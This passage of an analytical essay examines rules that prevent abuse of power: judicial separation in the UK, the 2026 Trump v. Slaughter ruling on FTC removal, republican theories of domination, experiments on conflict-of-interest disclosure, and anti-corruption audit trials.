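Until recently, this fusion of powers also included the judiciary. The Lord Chancellor was a cabinet minister, the presiding officer of the House of Lords and the head of the judiciary in England and Wales. Hailsham held the post both before and after his warning. The country's most senior judges, the law lords, were members of the legislature and could speak and vote on bills.

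Two cases in the European Court of Human Rights made this harder to defend. In *Procola v. Luxembourg* (1995), an association of dairy farmers challenged milk quotas before Luxembourg's Council of State, which both advised the government on draft rules and judged disputes about them. Four of the five members who heard the farmers' case had already helped advise on the quota rules. The European Court held that this alone gave the farmers enough reason to doubt those members' impartiality.

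In *McGonnell v. United Kingdom* (2000), Richard McGonnell wanted permission to live in a converted packing shed on his land in Guernsey, a self-governing island under the British Crown. The island's Bailiff, who presided over his planning appeal, had also presided over Guernsey's parliament when it adopted the plan that stood in McGonnell's way. Nobody suggested that the Bailiff was actually biased. The European Court of Human Rights still found a breach of the right to a fair trial, though it stressed that the European Convention on Human Rights did not commit countries to any particular theory of the separation of powers.

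The British government announced in 2003 that it would take the law lords out of Parliament. Its reason was that the law had become stricter about anything that might appear to undermine a court's independence, and it did not accuse the law lords of partiality. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 ended the Lord Chancellor's role as a judge, created an independent commission to select judges, and set up the UK Supreme Court, which opened in 2009 with law lords as its first justices. Critics asked what problem this solved, since few people could name a case that the old arrangement had corrupted. A defender of prophylactic rules would answer that it is better to move the judges before there is such a case. The reforms did not separate the government from the Commons, and the close link between them that Bagehot had described remained.

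### Who may fire a commissioner?

The United States has recently moved the other way, towards giving the President more control within the executive branch. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five seats. Commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. A 1914 statute allowed the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018. He cited none of these grounds, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

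She sued and won in the trial court, relying on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same statute against President Franklin Roosevelt. Courts had at first applied that decision broadly to protect members of other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the statute's removal protection violated the separation of powers and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

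Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single President, and that those who exercise it for him must answer to him. Roberts reasoned that the FTC's members exercise executive power because the agency writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies under some 80 statutes, so the President must be free to fire them. He relied heavily on *Myers*, the postmaster case. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, thought that the Constitution left the question of removal to Congress, which had created agencies on the FTC's model for well over a century. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, also objects that the majority simply assumed that commissioners exercise the President's power.

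Both sides cited the founders and said they were guarding against the concentration of power. Roberts saw the danger in officials whom nobody can hold responsible. He quoted Hamilton's warning that having more than one person at the head of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". James Wilson had said at the Constitutional Convention that a council more often covers up misconduct than prevents it. Voters can punish a bad decision only if they know who made it. Roberts also denied that independence keeps agencies out of politics, arguing that commissioners who need not fear the President become more dependent on Congress.

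The commissioner in the 1935 case, William Humphrey, gives this argument some support. He was a former Republican congressman with close ties to Northwest timber companies, which the FTC had investigated. The statute limited Roosevelt's power to remove him but did nothing about his ties to the industry.

Sotomayor argued that Congress had seen a danger in giving the President so much power over the economy without a check on partisan control, and had therefore combined several safeguards. The others depend on the one the Court removed, the limit on the President's power to fire commissioners. Seven-year terms and a limit of three seats per party mean little if the President can fire commissioners at any time, including everyone from the other party. By the time of the decision, the FTC had two members left. Sotomayor warned that a President could use an agency without these protections to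 punish his enemies and reward his friends.

Roberts and Sotomayor disagree partly about prevention and punishment. Roberts wants voters to know whom to punish, so that a president is more likely to be punished for an abuse, while Sotomayor wants to make the abuse harder to commit. Roberts's argument is strongest for ordinary bad policy, which voters can see and reverse four years later. It is weaker against a second-term president, who cannot run again, and weakest when the abuse affects the election itself. For example, a president who used broadcasting licences to silence his critics would be choosing what voters heard about him.

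Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but described the danger at least as vividly as the dissent did. Congress had given the independent agencies power to make rules and judge cases as well as to enforce the law, perhaps because it believed that no president could control them, but now a president could control them all. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour might survive an investigation by the communications regulator and then face a hostile FTC rule, a workplace-safety case and a prosecution for a new crime defined by the securities regulator. He quoted *Federalist 47* on the accumulation of powers, and proposed giving the legislative and judicial powers back to Congress and the courts rather than protecting commissioners again.

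His example is another form of the capture problem. Before the ruling, a president who wanted to ruin a company had to win over several commissions whose members he could not dismiss at will. Now he can put pressure on all of them with the threat of dismissal. The commissions were never fully independent of one another or of him, since he picked their chairs and filled their vacancies. The risks of each being captured were therefore already linked, but the ruling links them much more closely.

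The majority left room for one large exception. The Supreme Court said that its decision did not cast doubt on the independence of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because the banks Congress chartered in the early republic had also been free of full presidential control. On the same day, the Court ruled on Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. According to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court held narrowly that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter* reported that she remained in office while the litigation continued.

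Sotomayor quoted the Cook decision's remark that the founders knew that even the "suspicion" of political control over money could do harm. This is the usual argument for a prophylactic rule, and she asked why it should apply only to monetary policy. The majority gave a historical answer, which doesn't show that a president is less likely to misuse the power to prosecute companies than the power to set interest rates.

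If the ruling leads to abuse, Congress will find it hard to respond. It gave the agencies their powers by simple majorities, but a president who wants to keep control of those powers can veto any bill that takes them back. Gorsuch called this a ratchet. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which in a full Congress means 290 representatives and 67 senators, many of them from the president's own party.

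## Is unchecked power wrong even if it is never abused?

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, and the historian Quentin Skinner think that people who live under unchecked power are unfree even if its holder never uses it. The case for dividing power has so far depended instead on how much abuse vetoes and independent courts might prevent. By that reasoning, if a ruler could jail anyone but never would, he harms nobody and checks on him are a waste of money.

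### The kindly master

A slave with a kind master might work at a trade he chose, keep what he earns and say what he thinks. On one common view, freedom is the absence of *interference*, so someone is free to do a thing if nobody prevents or punishes it. By that definition, the slave would be about as free as a citizen.

Pettit and Skinner think a slave whose master lets him do as he likes isn't free at all, because the master could withdraw that permission at any time and nobody would stop him. They call this condition *domination*, which means being subject to another person's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that person ever uses it.

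Philosophers call this view *republicanism*, after the Roman republic. Romans contrasted the free person, whose choices the law protected, with the slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. In *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), Skinner traced the idea to the English opponents of Charles I, who complained that the king's discretionary powers made them slaves even when he did not use those powers.

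Interference can also occur without domination. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, retells Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less. The man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he asks for the key one evening and the friend refuses to return it that night, the friend is interfering, but on the man's own terms. Republicans hope that citizens can relate to their laws in a similar way.

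### When does power dominate?

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with a person if he removes one of her options, replaces it (typically by attaching a penalty), misleads her about it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. Suppose an employer can fire a worker for her political views. If he lets everyone speak freely at election time, she can say what she likes, but only because he allows it.

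Domination requires somebody who already has the power. A gang that might form next year and take over a town dominates nobody yet. Pettit distinguishes what is *possible for* an existing person or group from the mere possibility *that* such a group will appear. He adds that people can't use a power they don't know about, so a landlord who has no idea that he owns a house cannot evict the family living in it. The weaker party, however, can be dominated without knowing about the power. A worker who finds out years later that her employer could have fired her for speaking was unfree at the time.

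Power is *uncontrolled* (the older word is "arbitrary") if its holder can use it or not as he pleases, even if he uses it well. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) reports that republicans disagree about who must control it. Some say it must be the person at risk, while others accept allies or the law. They agree that the control must still work if the powerful person changes his mind.

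Neither kindness nor moral principle meets this condition. The master can stop being kind, and a person who thinks it wrong to interfere may still interfere out of weakness or malice. According to Simpson, Pettit would accept an inner barrier only if it made the person unable to interfere, as a phobia does. A court that will release a prisoner whatever the ruler wants controls the ruler's power in a way that the ruler's sincere promise never to jail anyone does not.

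No protection is perfect, so republicans need a standard for how much is enough. Pettit proposes the *eyeball test*, under which people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test covers only the *basic liberties*, such as speech, association and choosing where to live. Social disapproval may sometimes be enough to restrain a rich neighbour, but Pettit wants the state to face elections, protest and court challenges, as well as limits on its power to single people out. Someone who learns that the government will build a prison near her home should then have good reason to put it down to bad luck, and not necessarily to officials' ill will.

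If this is right, a check has value even when it never has to stop anyone. Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies. Someone who has antibodies is immune even if the virus never reaches her, because immunity consists in having them. Similarly, a court that would free a newspaper editor if she were arrested makes her less subject to the ruler even before anyone tries to arrest her.

### Is risk all that matters?

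Suppose a ruler has a probability *w* of wanting to jail the editor in a given year, and that courts and other checks would stop him with probability *c*. Her risk of jail is

w × (1 − c)

In an invented example, a kind queen with unchecked power has a 0.1% chance of wanting to jail an editor, so the editor's risk of being jailed is 0.1%. A vindictive president has a 5% chance of wanting to jail the editor, but the courts would stop him 98% of the time, so the risk is also 0.1%. Someone who cares only about risk should be indifferent between the two countries. Republican theorists look mainly at the chance that a ruler who wanted to jail the editor would succeed. That chance is 100% under the queen and 2% under the president, so they would say the queen dominates the editor much more.

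Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a version of freedom as non-interference, think probability can explain what is wrong with the master's power. On their view, set out in Carter and Shnayderman's *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (2018), a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to stop her *if she tries* to do something. A ruler who jails only his critics may never jail anyone, because everyone keeps quiet. But the editor is still unfree to criticise him, because he would probably jail her if she did.

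Carter and Kramer also count combinations of actions when they measure freedom. A slave who has to flatter his master may be able to insult him today or visit the market next week, but he can't do both, as a free man can. They can therefore treat flattery and self-censorship as signs of lost freedom without mentioning domination.

This argument covers most kindly masters, whose kindness depends on the slave's good behaviour, but not a master who would stay kind whatever the slave did. Liberals such as Carter and Kramer reply that such a master is highly unrealistic, and that if he did exist, nobody would have to fear him and there would be no reason to call his slave unfree. Pettit answers that the slave has two complaints: one about the risk of interference, which shrinks as the risk does, and one about being in someone's power, which stays the same however small the risk becomes.

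The master in this example is imaginary, so neither side can easily prove the other wrong about him. But Carter and Shnayderman also argue that if the mere possibility of interference removes freedom, as the republican view holds, then nobody has ever been free. There is always some chance that a group will seize the state and gain absolute power over its citizens.

Pettit can reply that such a group doesn't have the power yet, so people should worry about it only as much as it is likely to appear. That is a reasonable answer, but it narrows the disagreement, because republicans then also use probability to judge whether someone will *acquire* unchecked power. They only refuse to let probability settle the matter once someone has that power. Kramer, one of republicanism's main critics, doubts that this distinction makes much practical difference, since the best way to make oppression unlikely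 is usually to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress. His argument supports what Bray calls power rules. Carter (2008) likewise says in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that he and Kramer were criticising the republican account of what freedom means, not republican policies.

### Can any crowd dominate anyone?

Thomas Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can overpower him alone, though any two could together. If one is eager to attack and the others refuse, the slave is clearly at the mercy of the two who refuse. If all three are kind, he is safer but still depends on their goodwill, which republicans say does not count as a control.

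Simpson's real-life example is a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. Suppose every villager sincerely comes to reject the caste system. The Dalit now draws water without fear, but only because his neighbours' convictions have changed. If convictions don't count as a check on power, he is as unfree as before. So is everyone else, including kings and generals, because there are always enough people nearby to overpower any one person.

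If the police are to solve this problem, someone has to control the state. Republicans give that task to the people, who can vote, protest and, as a last resort, revolt. No citizen can revolt alone, so the power to revolt must belong to a crowd that has not yet formed. Simpson argues that if such a crowd can bring down a government, it can also attack any individual. If it can't bring down a government, nobody controls the state, and the state dominates everyone. He concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

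Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could organise are different from people who are ready to act. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two strangers who live nearby would each like to attack her, but could do it only together. Neither knows what the other wants, they have no plan, and asking around would be dangerous, so as things stand they are unable to attack her. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South a century ago all knew that if one of them ordered a Black customer out, the others would back the order, so they dominated that customer even if nobody said a word.

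On this account, the people can restrain a government because each citizen can expect others to support a protest against serious abuse. Citizens have no similar expectation that others would join them in attacking an arbitrary neighbour. Pettit compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan to run down cyclists.

The reply works well for strangers in a park but less well for the three masters, who presumably know one another. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear masters who could easily organise. But they say that those masters still don't dominate him, and that he fears the *probability* that they will become able to act together. So they explain his fear much as Carter and Kramer would. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom might be possible,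 but that its demand for protection is too vague to be sure.

Even if the reply is right about crowds, it is no reassurance about armies, police forces or disciplined political parties. Members of these groups already have leaders and plans, and they know that the others will probably follow orders.

### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny agrees that the kindly master wrongs his slave but gives a different reason. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath anyone else in a social hierarchy. Someone can rank above another person by having power over her, or by receiving more regard than she does for no good reason.

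Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, describes a law that announces harsher punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people. If both punishments deter equally well, the law gives nobody extra power, but it still treats Black people as inferior, which is hard to explain as domination. Kolodny calls domination an "unstable amalgam" of two separate concerns, invasion by others and social hierarchy.

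*Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) defends republicanism using Dorothea Gädeke's view that domination requires a lasting imbalance of power rooted in social structures. On this view, a passer-by who could hit someone does not dominate him. Kolodny replies that this is really a theory of hierarchy.

Pettit accepts that inferiority is a real complaint but denies that it can replace domination. Even Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below an organisation, yet a government or a company can have power over people. Pettit also argues that inferiority, as Kolodny defines it, depends too much on attitudes. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Torvald could stop subordinating her by wishing her well and regretting his power, and she could end her subordination by refusing to defer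 to him. Pettit thinks Nora would still need a change in the law, and he objects that Kolodny's view would let people blame her for her own submission.

This is a good objection to relying on attitudes alone, but Kolodny doesn't propose to do that in politics. He wants officials to answer to citizens, and he thinks equal influence over officials' decisions helps to stop them from being anyone's superiors. Pettit complains that Kolodny leaves it unclear whether a constitution must force these conditions on officials or officials could meet them by choice. If choice is enough, a sufficiently conscientious ruler wouldn't need outside checks.

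### Does a trustworthy ruler need checks?

If only the probability of abuse matters, good character can take the place of checks. A country could replace the vindictive president with the kind queen and close its courts to the editor without raising the editor's risk of jail, and it would save money. If domination matters, the change would make the editor less free. Evidence that the queen is trustworthy shows that *w* is low, but it doesn't answer the editor's complaint that *c* is zero.

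In practice, the two views often support the same institutions. Nobody can measure a 0.1% chance that a queen will turn cruel, and the heir who inherits her powers may not be as kind, so even someone who cares only about risk has good reason to want courts. The views lead to different conclusions when the evidence of good character is strong and the checks are burdensome.

The break-even calculation for preventive rules gives a rough idea of how much the answer could matter. At an abuse rate of 0.5%, the rule lost $95,000 per post each year. A republican could still support it if it ended each official's domination of the people under them, and if ending that domination was worth more than $95,000 per post each year. It is not clear how anyone would put a price on that.

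The argument also doesn't justify every check. A republican may decide that some domination is better than a government that cannot act in an emergency. And because the eyeball test covers only the basic liberties, the argument supports some prophylactic rules much better than others. The road official's shares may lead her to choose the wrong firm, but they don't let her decide where the losing bidders may live or what they may say. The case for Section 208 therefore has to rest mainly on the risk of bad decisions and on public trust, while the republican argument also supports giving a court the power to free the editor, even if the ruler would never abuse his power.

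## Does acting early reduce abuse?

The republican argument would support some checks on power even if they prevented no abuse. Most other preventive rules have to be justified by their results, which are hard to measure because officials hide their abuses and governments almost never choose at random which officials must step aside. Researchers have therefore tested parts of the question, such as whether people can ignore a conflict of interest, what happens when they disclose it, and how much officials steal when they know they will be audited.

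### Can a paid adviser be fair in private?

A rule that makes someone step aside is based on the assumption that she can't simply decide to be fair. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with 112 people in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a company, and the other two advised them. Everyone read the same facts about the company. The advisers first gave opinions that the buyer and seller would both see. Each adviser then wrote a valuation for the experimenter alone, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

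In private, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had affected their valuations but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their figures by about $0.1 million, but their figures were $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

How the advisers were paid made no clear difference to their bias. Some earned more if their client got a better price and others hoped for more work from the client, but those paid a flat $9 were biased too. In a second experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser got the flat fee, and the two sides' private valuations still differed by more than $5 million. More than half of these advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were.

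These results support Samet and Valsan's view that self-deception is a problem even for honest fiduciaries. An adviser on a flat fee gained nothing by being biased and could lose $3, so a harsher penalty for dishonesty would not have addressed the cause of the bias. The results also suggest that removing the financial incentive may not be enough, because someone on a fixed fee can still favour the person she thinks of as her client.

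Moore and colleagues found a smaller effect among professionals. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five deliberately unclear accounting problems. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' own valuations was not. The auditors had reason to watch for bias, since they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that had collapsed in scandal, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

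Every adviser in the laboratory experiments had a client, so the experiments can't establish how far each side moved from a neutral view. No participant risked a lawsuit or a career. The advisers had also just taken a side in public and may have wanted to stay consistent. This limits what the experiments can show, but it also supports early recusal, because an official who steps aside at the start never has a position to defend. The experiments don't show how often a real official's shares change who wins a contract.

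### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place and can make advice worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, an experiment with 147 students. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each jar to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with conflicted advisers, estimators saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosing the adviser's incentive.

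Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48 on average, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The researchers give two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount their advice (*strategic exaggeration*), or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (*moral licensing*). Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more after a disclosure, not enough to offset the extra $4. They earned $1.25 a round when the conflict was disclosed and $1.59 when it was hidden, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

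The harm to the estimators is less certain than the effect on the advisers. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, acknowledges that people tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was $18.14, close to the true average of $18.16, although individual guesses were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second study in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, with much better information. Disclosure again made conflicted advisers exaggerate more.

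This house-price study appeared in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), and Sunita Sah repeated it in 2019. The entry of the same name in FORRT's atlas of replications records her attempt as successful, though she reproduced only part of the original result. Her advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure, but she found little or no sign that the people they advised made higher or less accurate estimates. When she pooled her data with the original study's, disclosure did leave those people worse off financially.

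Other experiments have not reproduced even the effect on advisers. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers did not think deception more acceptable after disclosing their interests. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure tends to do well in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own finding, but his objection is reasonable, because it is easier to ignore a known liar than a doctor who sincerely believes her biased advice.

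Part of the disagreement may depend on whether advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a large grid of dots and told them how many were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. When every adviser had a conflict, disclosure made their advice more biased, as in the coin experiment. In a second experiment, advisers could choose between a payment for accuracy and a larger payment for a high guess. The larger payment was chosen by 63% of advisers who would not have to disclose the conflict and 33% of those who would. The people they advised were right 35% of the time with disclosure, compared with 14% without it.

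| What the researchers measured | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Average advice on a jar of coins (advisers without a conflict: $16.48) | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average advice on a house price (advisers without a conflict: about $204,500) | $236,137 | $255,394 |
| Average exaggeration in the dots task when nobody could avoid the conflict | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Advisers who took on a conflict they could avoid | 63% | 33% |
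| Ferry passengers who followed bad advice | 20% | 42% |

In the dots experiment, disclosure helped mainly because advisers gave up their conflicts of interest. A public register might similarly persuade the road official to sell her shares before she takes office. Disclosure would help much less with a surgeon who earns more by operating, since she can't easily give up surgery to avoid the conflict.

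*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review of Sah's work with colleagues, describes the experiment with ferry passengers. A man offered over 250 passengers either $5 for completing a survey or a ticket in a lottery that paid less on average. Only 8% chose the lottery when he gave no advice, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. Passengers did not want to cost him his bonus or imply that he was biased.

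The pressure is much weaker when someone else discloses the conflict of interest. In a related experiment with dice, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser told them about the conflict, but only 52% did when a third party told them. This is encouraging for public registers, because journalists and losing bidders can read them without embarrassment. But people may do nothing with the information. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, posted letters telling patients before their appointments if their doctor had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000. In a randomised trial with just over 1,900 patients, 57% of those sent the letter knew about the ties, but the group trusted their doctors as much as other patients did and kept as many appointments.

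Registers of politicians' interests are harder to test. *Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov and colleagues, 2010) compared rules and practice in 175 countries. Public disclosure was associated with lower corruption, but disclosure only to parliament was not. This fits the idea that a register needs readers outside parliament, but the countries that disclosed more were also richer and more democratic and had a freer press, any of which could reduce corruption without a register. Many of the laws also revealed little to the public in practice. About two-thirds of countries had some disclosure law, but fewer than a third of all countries let the public see the disclosures, and on average the public could get less than a sixth of the potentially useful information.

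### Removing the conflict

The best field evidence for removing a conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid these auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually higher.

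The researchers changed this system for 233 plants, chosen at random from 473. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes, each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent agencies re-measured a random sample of the auditors' results, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants reduced their emissions.

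This trial is unusually strong evidence because the researchers could measure the pollution themselves instead of relying on opinions about who was honest. But they changed several things at once, and the results don't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment and central payment are prophylactic rules about motive, because they remove the auditor's reason to please the plant. Repeat measurements make a false report easier to catch, which is closer to ordinary deterrence. A flat fee did not eliminate bias in the experiments by Moore and colleagues, so taking the choice of auditor away from the plants may have mattered a great deal.

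A second test comes from American teaching hospitals, some of which have restricted visits and gifts from drug company salespeople. Larkin and colleagues (2017) compared about 2,100 doctors at 19 such hospitals with about 24,600 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the restrictions. The promoted drugs' share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 percentage points, from an average of about 19%. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that restricted both gifts and access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the other eight. The hospitals chose their own policies, so those with strict rules may have differed in other ways. A prescription for a promoted drug isn't necessarily an abuse, but the salespeople had probably influenced doctors who changed what they prescribed after the restrictions.

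### Making punishment more certain

Better enforcement after the fact also reduces abuse. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. There were 608 of them, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. The government normally audited about 4% of projects. Olken raised this to 100% in a randomly chosen group of villages and told them in advance.

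To find out how much money was missing, he had engineers estimate the price and quantity of everything that went into each road, and compared the total with the village's accounts. This largely avoids a common problem in corruption research, where a fall in reported abuse may only mean that people are hiding it better. The audits cut missing spending by eight percentage points, enough to justify their cost, even though the audit agency itself had a poor reputation, as *Controlling Corruption* notes in its summary of the study.

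Corruption had been taking more than 20% of reported budgets, so most of the losses continued even though every village in the group expected an audit. An audit doesn't guarantee punishment, so the probability of punishment, p in the deterrence condition, may still have been low. Some officials also changed their methods. Olken found that audited projects gave more paid work to relatives of village leaders, which an auditor is less likely to count as theft.

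He also tried getting more villagers to take part in monitoring, which had little effect on average. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, according to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*. Workers know whether they have been paid, but few people can tell by looking at a road that it contains too little gravel. A disclosure rule has the same problem when the people it informs have neither the knowledge nor the time to check.

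Brazil has run a much larger programme, in which a public lottery selected municipalities for federal audits. By 2015 it had reached nearly 2,000 of them. The lottery picked some more than once, so in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) could compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Previously audited municipalities had 8% less corruption, and an audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to fear of the courts and other non-electoral consequences, and relatively little to fear of the voters. They measured corruption from what auditors found in the records, so they could have missed theft that left the paperwork in order, which Olken's engineers could detect.

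The two audit studies are a serious challenge to the view that prevention is always better. They have larger samples than most research on prophylactic rules, and they support the idea that officials steal less when they expect to be caught. But in both countries the auditors came from outside, and a village head or a mayor could not dismiss them. Neither study covers an official who could dismiss the auditors, such as a president who controls the courts.

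### Comparing whole countries

Nobody can assign constitutions at random, so evidence about large institutions comes mostly from comparing countries. One of the most careful comparisons is *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* by Djankov and colleagues (2008). They asked lawyers in 72 countries how local law would treat the same hypothetical deal, in which a businessman has a company he controls buy trucks from another company that he owns almost entirely. From the answers, they scored two kinds of protection for the first company's other shareholders. Protections before the deal include disclosure, independent review and approval by shareholders with no stake in it. Protections afterwards were scored by how easily shareholders can learn about the deal and prove wrongdoing in court.

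Countries with better overall protection against self-dealing had larger stock markets relative to their economies. Heavier fines and prison sentences for self-dealing did not seem to make a difference. The researchers recommended public disclosure combined with approval by disinterested shareholders, at least for large deals.

The scores don't settle whether prior approval works better than later litigation. Countries with an English legal tradition tended to score well on both, so their effects are hard to separate. The United States relied heavily on litigation and still had an enormous stock market. Large stock markets may also lead to stronger legal protections, because a country with many shareholders has many voters who want them. And the size of a stock market is at best an indirect measure of how much controlling shareholders take. The lawyers described the law as written, so a country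 with excellent statutes but very slow courts could get a high score.

Research on democratic decline has similar difficulties. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) found that democracies with strong judicial limits on the executive were less likely to become more authoritarian, and more likely to avoid collapse if they did. Only about one in five democracies avoided collapse once a decline had begun, which is a reason to strengthen the courts early. But the study used experts' ratings of judicial limits, which depend partly on whether the government obeys the courts. A government that has begun to ignore them will get a worse rating because of the behaviour the rating is supposed to predict. Courts may also look strong in countries where no leader has tried to capture them.

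More recent work complicates the claim that it is too late to act once a ruler has taken control. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) finds that 52% of turns towards authoritarian rule since 1900 were followed closely by a recovery. Over the last 30 years the figure was 73%, and about nine in ten recoveries brought democracy back to at least its earlier level. Capture is therefore often temporary, which weakens the argument from irreversible harm. But a later recovery doesn't help people whom the ruler killed or imprisoned in the meantime, and about a quarter of the recent cases did not recover.

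Some of the best evidence on limits to the accumulation of power is unfavourable to them. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the Brazilian audits to compare mayors who could run again with mayors in their final term, and found that those who could run again misappropriated 27% less. A term limit may still prevent a mayor from becoming too powerful to remove, but it also means that voters cannot punish misconduct in her last term by refusing to re-elect her.

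The best direct evidence is for rules that remove a conflict of interest, provided that someone enforces them. Evidence supports disclosure mainly where people can respond by giving up the conflict, or where outsiders can and will use the information. The support for dividing power and limiting its accumulation consists of correlations and plausible arguments, with nothing comparable to the Gujarat trial. The theoretical case for acting early is strongest for rulers who could disable their own punishment, but the best evidence concerns auditors, doctors and minor officials.

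## What do these rules cost, and when do they backfire?

A preventive rule can reduce abuse and still do more harm than good. It restricts people who would have behaved well, takes time to administer, and may give new power to whoever enforces it.

### A lifetime ban over $2,458

Bray lists three drawbacks of power rules: they tend to be too broad, they tempt legislators to pass laws that merely express disapproval, and they give enforcers more discretion.

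A federal gun law in the United States is a good example of overbreadth. It bars almost anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison from owning a gun. In 1995 Bryan Range, a Pennsylvanian, pleaded guilty to understating his family's income to get $2,458 in food stamps. He got probation, but the maximum sentence was five years, so he permanently lost the right to own a gun. The ban is supposed to keep guns from dangerous people, but nothing in his record suggested he was dangerous. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 2023 and, after the Supreme Court sent the case back, again in 2024.

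In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles, partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed some of these features and kept selling rifles that fired the same way. The feature list let legislators tell voters they had acted, but it took very little power from anyone. (The law's limit on the size of new magazines was more substantial.) Voters may find it hard to spot an ineffective limit on power, because in a year without abuses it looks the same as one that works.

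These rules can also leave a lot to the discretion of whoever enforces them. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign governments or companies to register with the Justice Department, with some exceptions. The department brought only seven criminal cases under the Act between 1966 and 2015. It then began to prosecute much more often, until in February 2025 the Attorney General told prosecutors to bring charges only for conduct that resembled traditional espionage. The Act had hardly changed, so a lobbyist's risk of prosecution depended largely on who ran the department. A government could prosecute its critics under such a rule and overlook violations by its friends.

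### The case for planning for the worst

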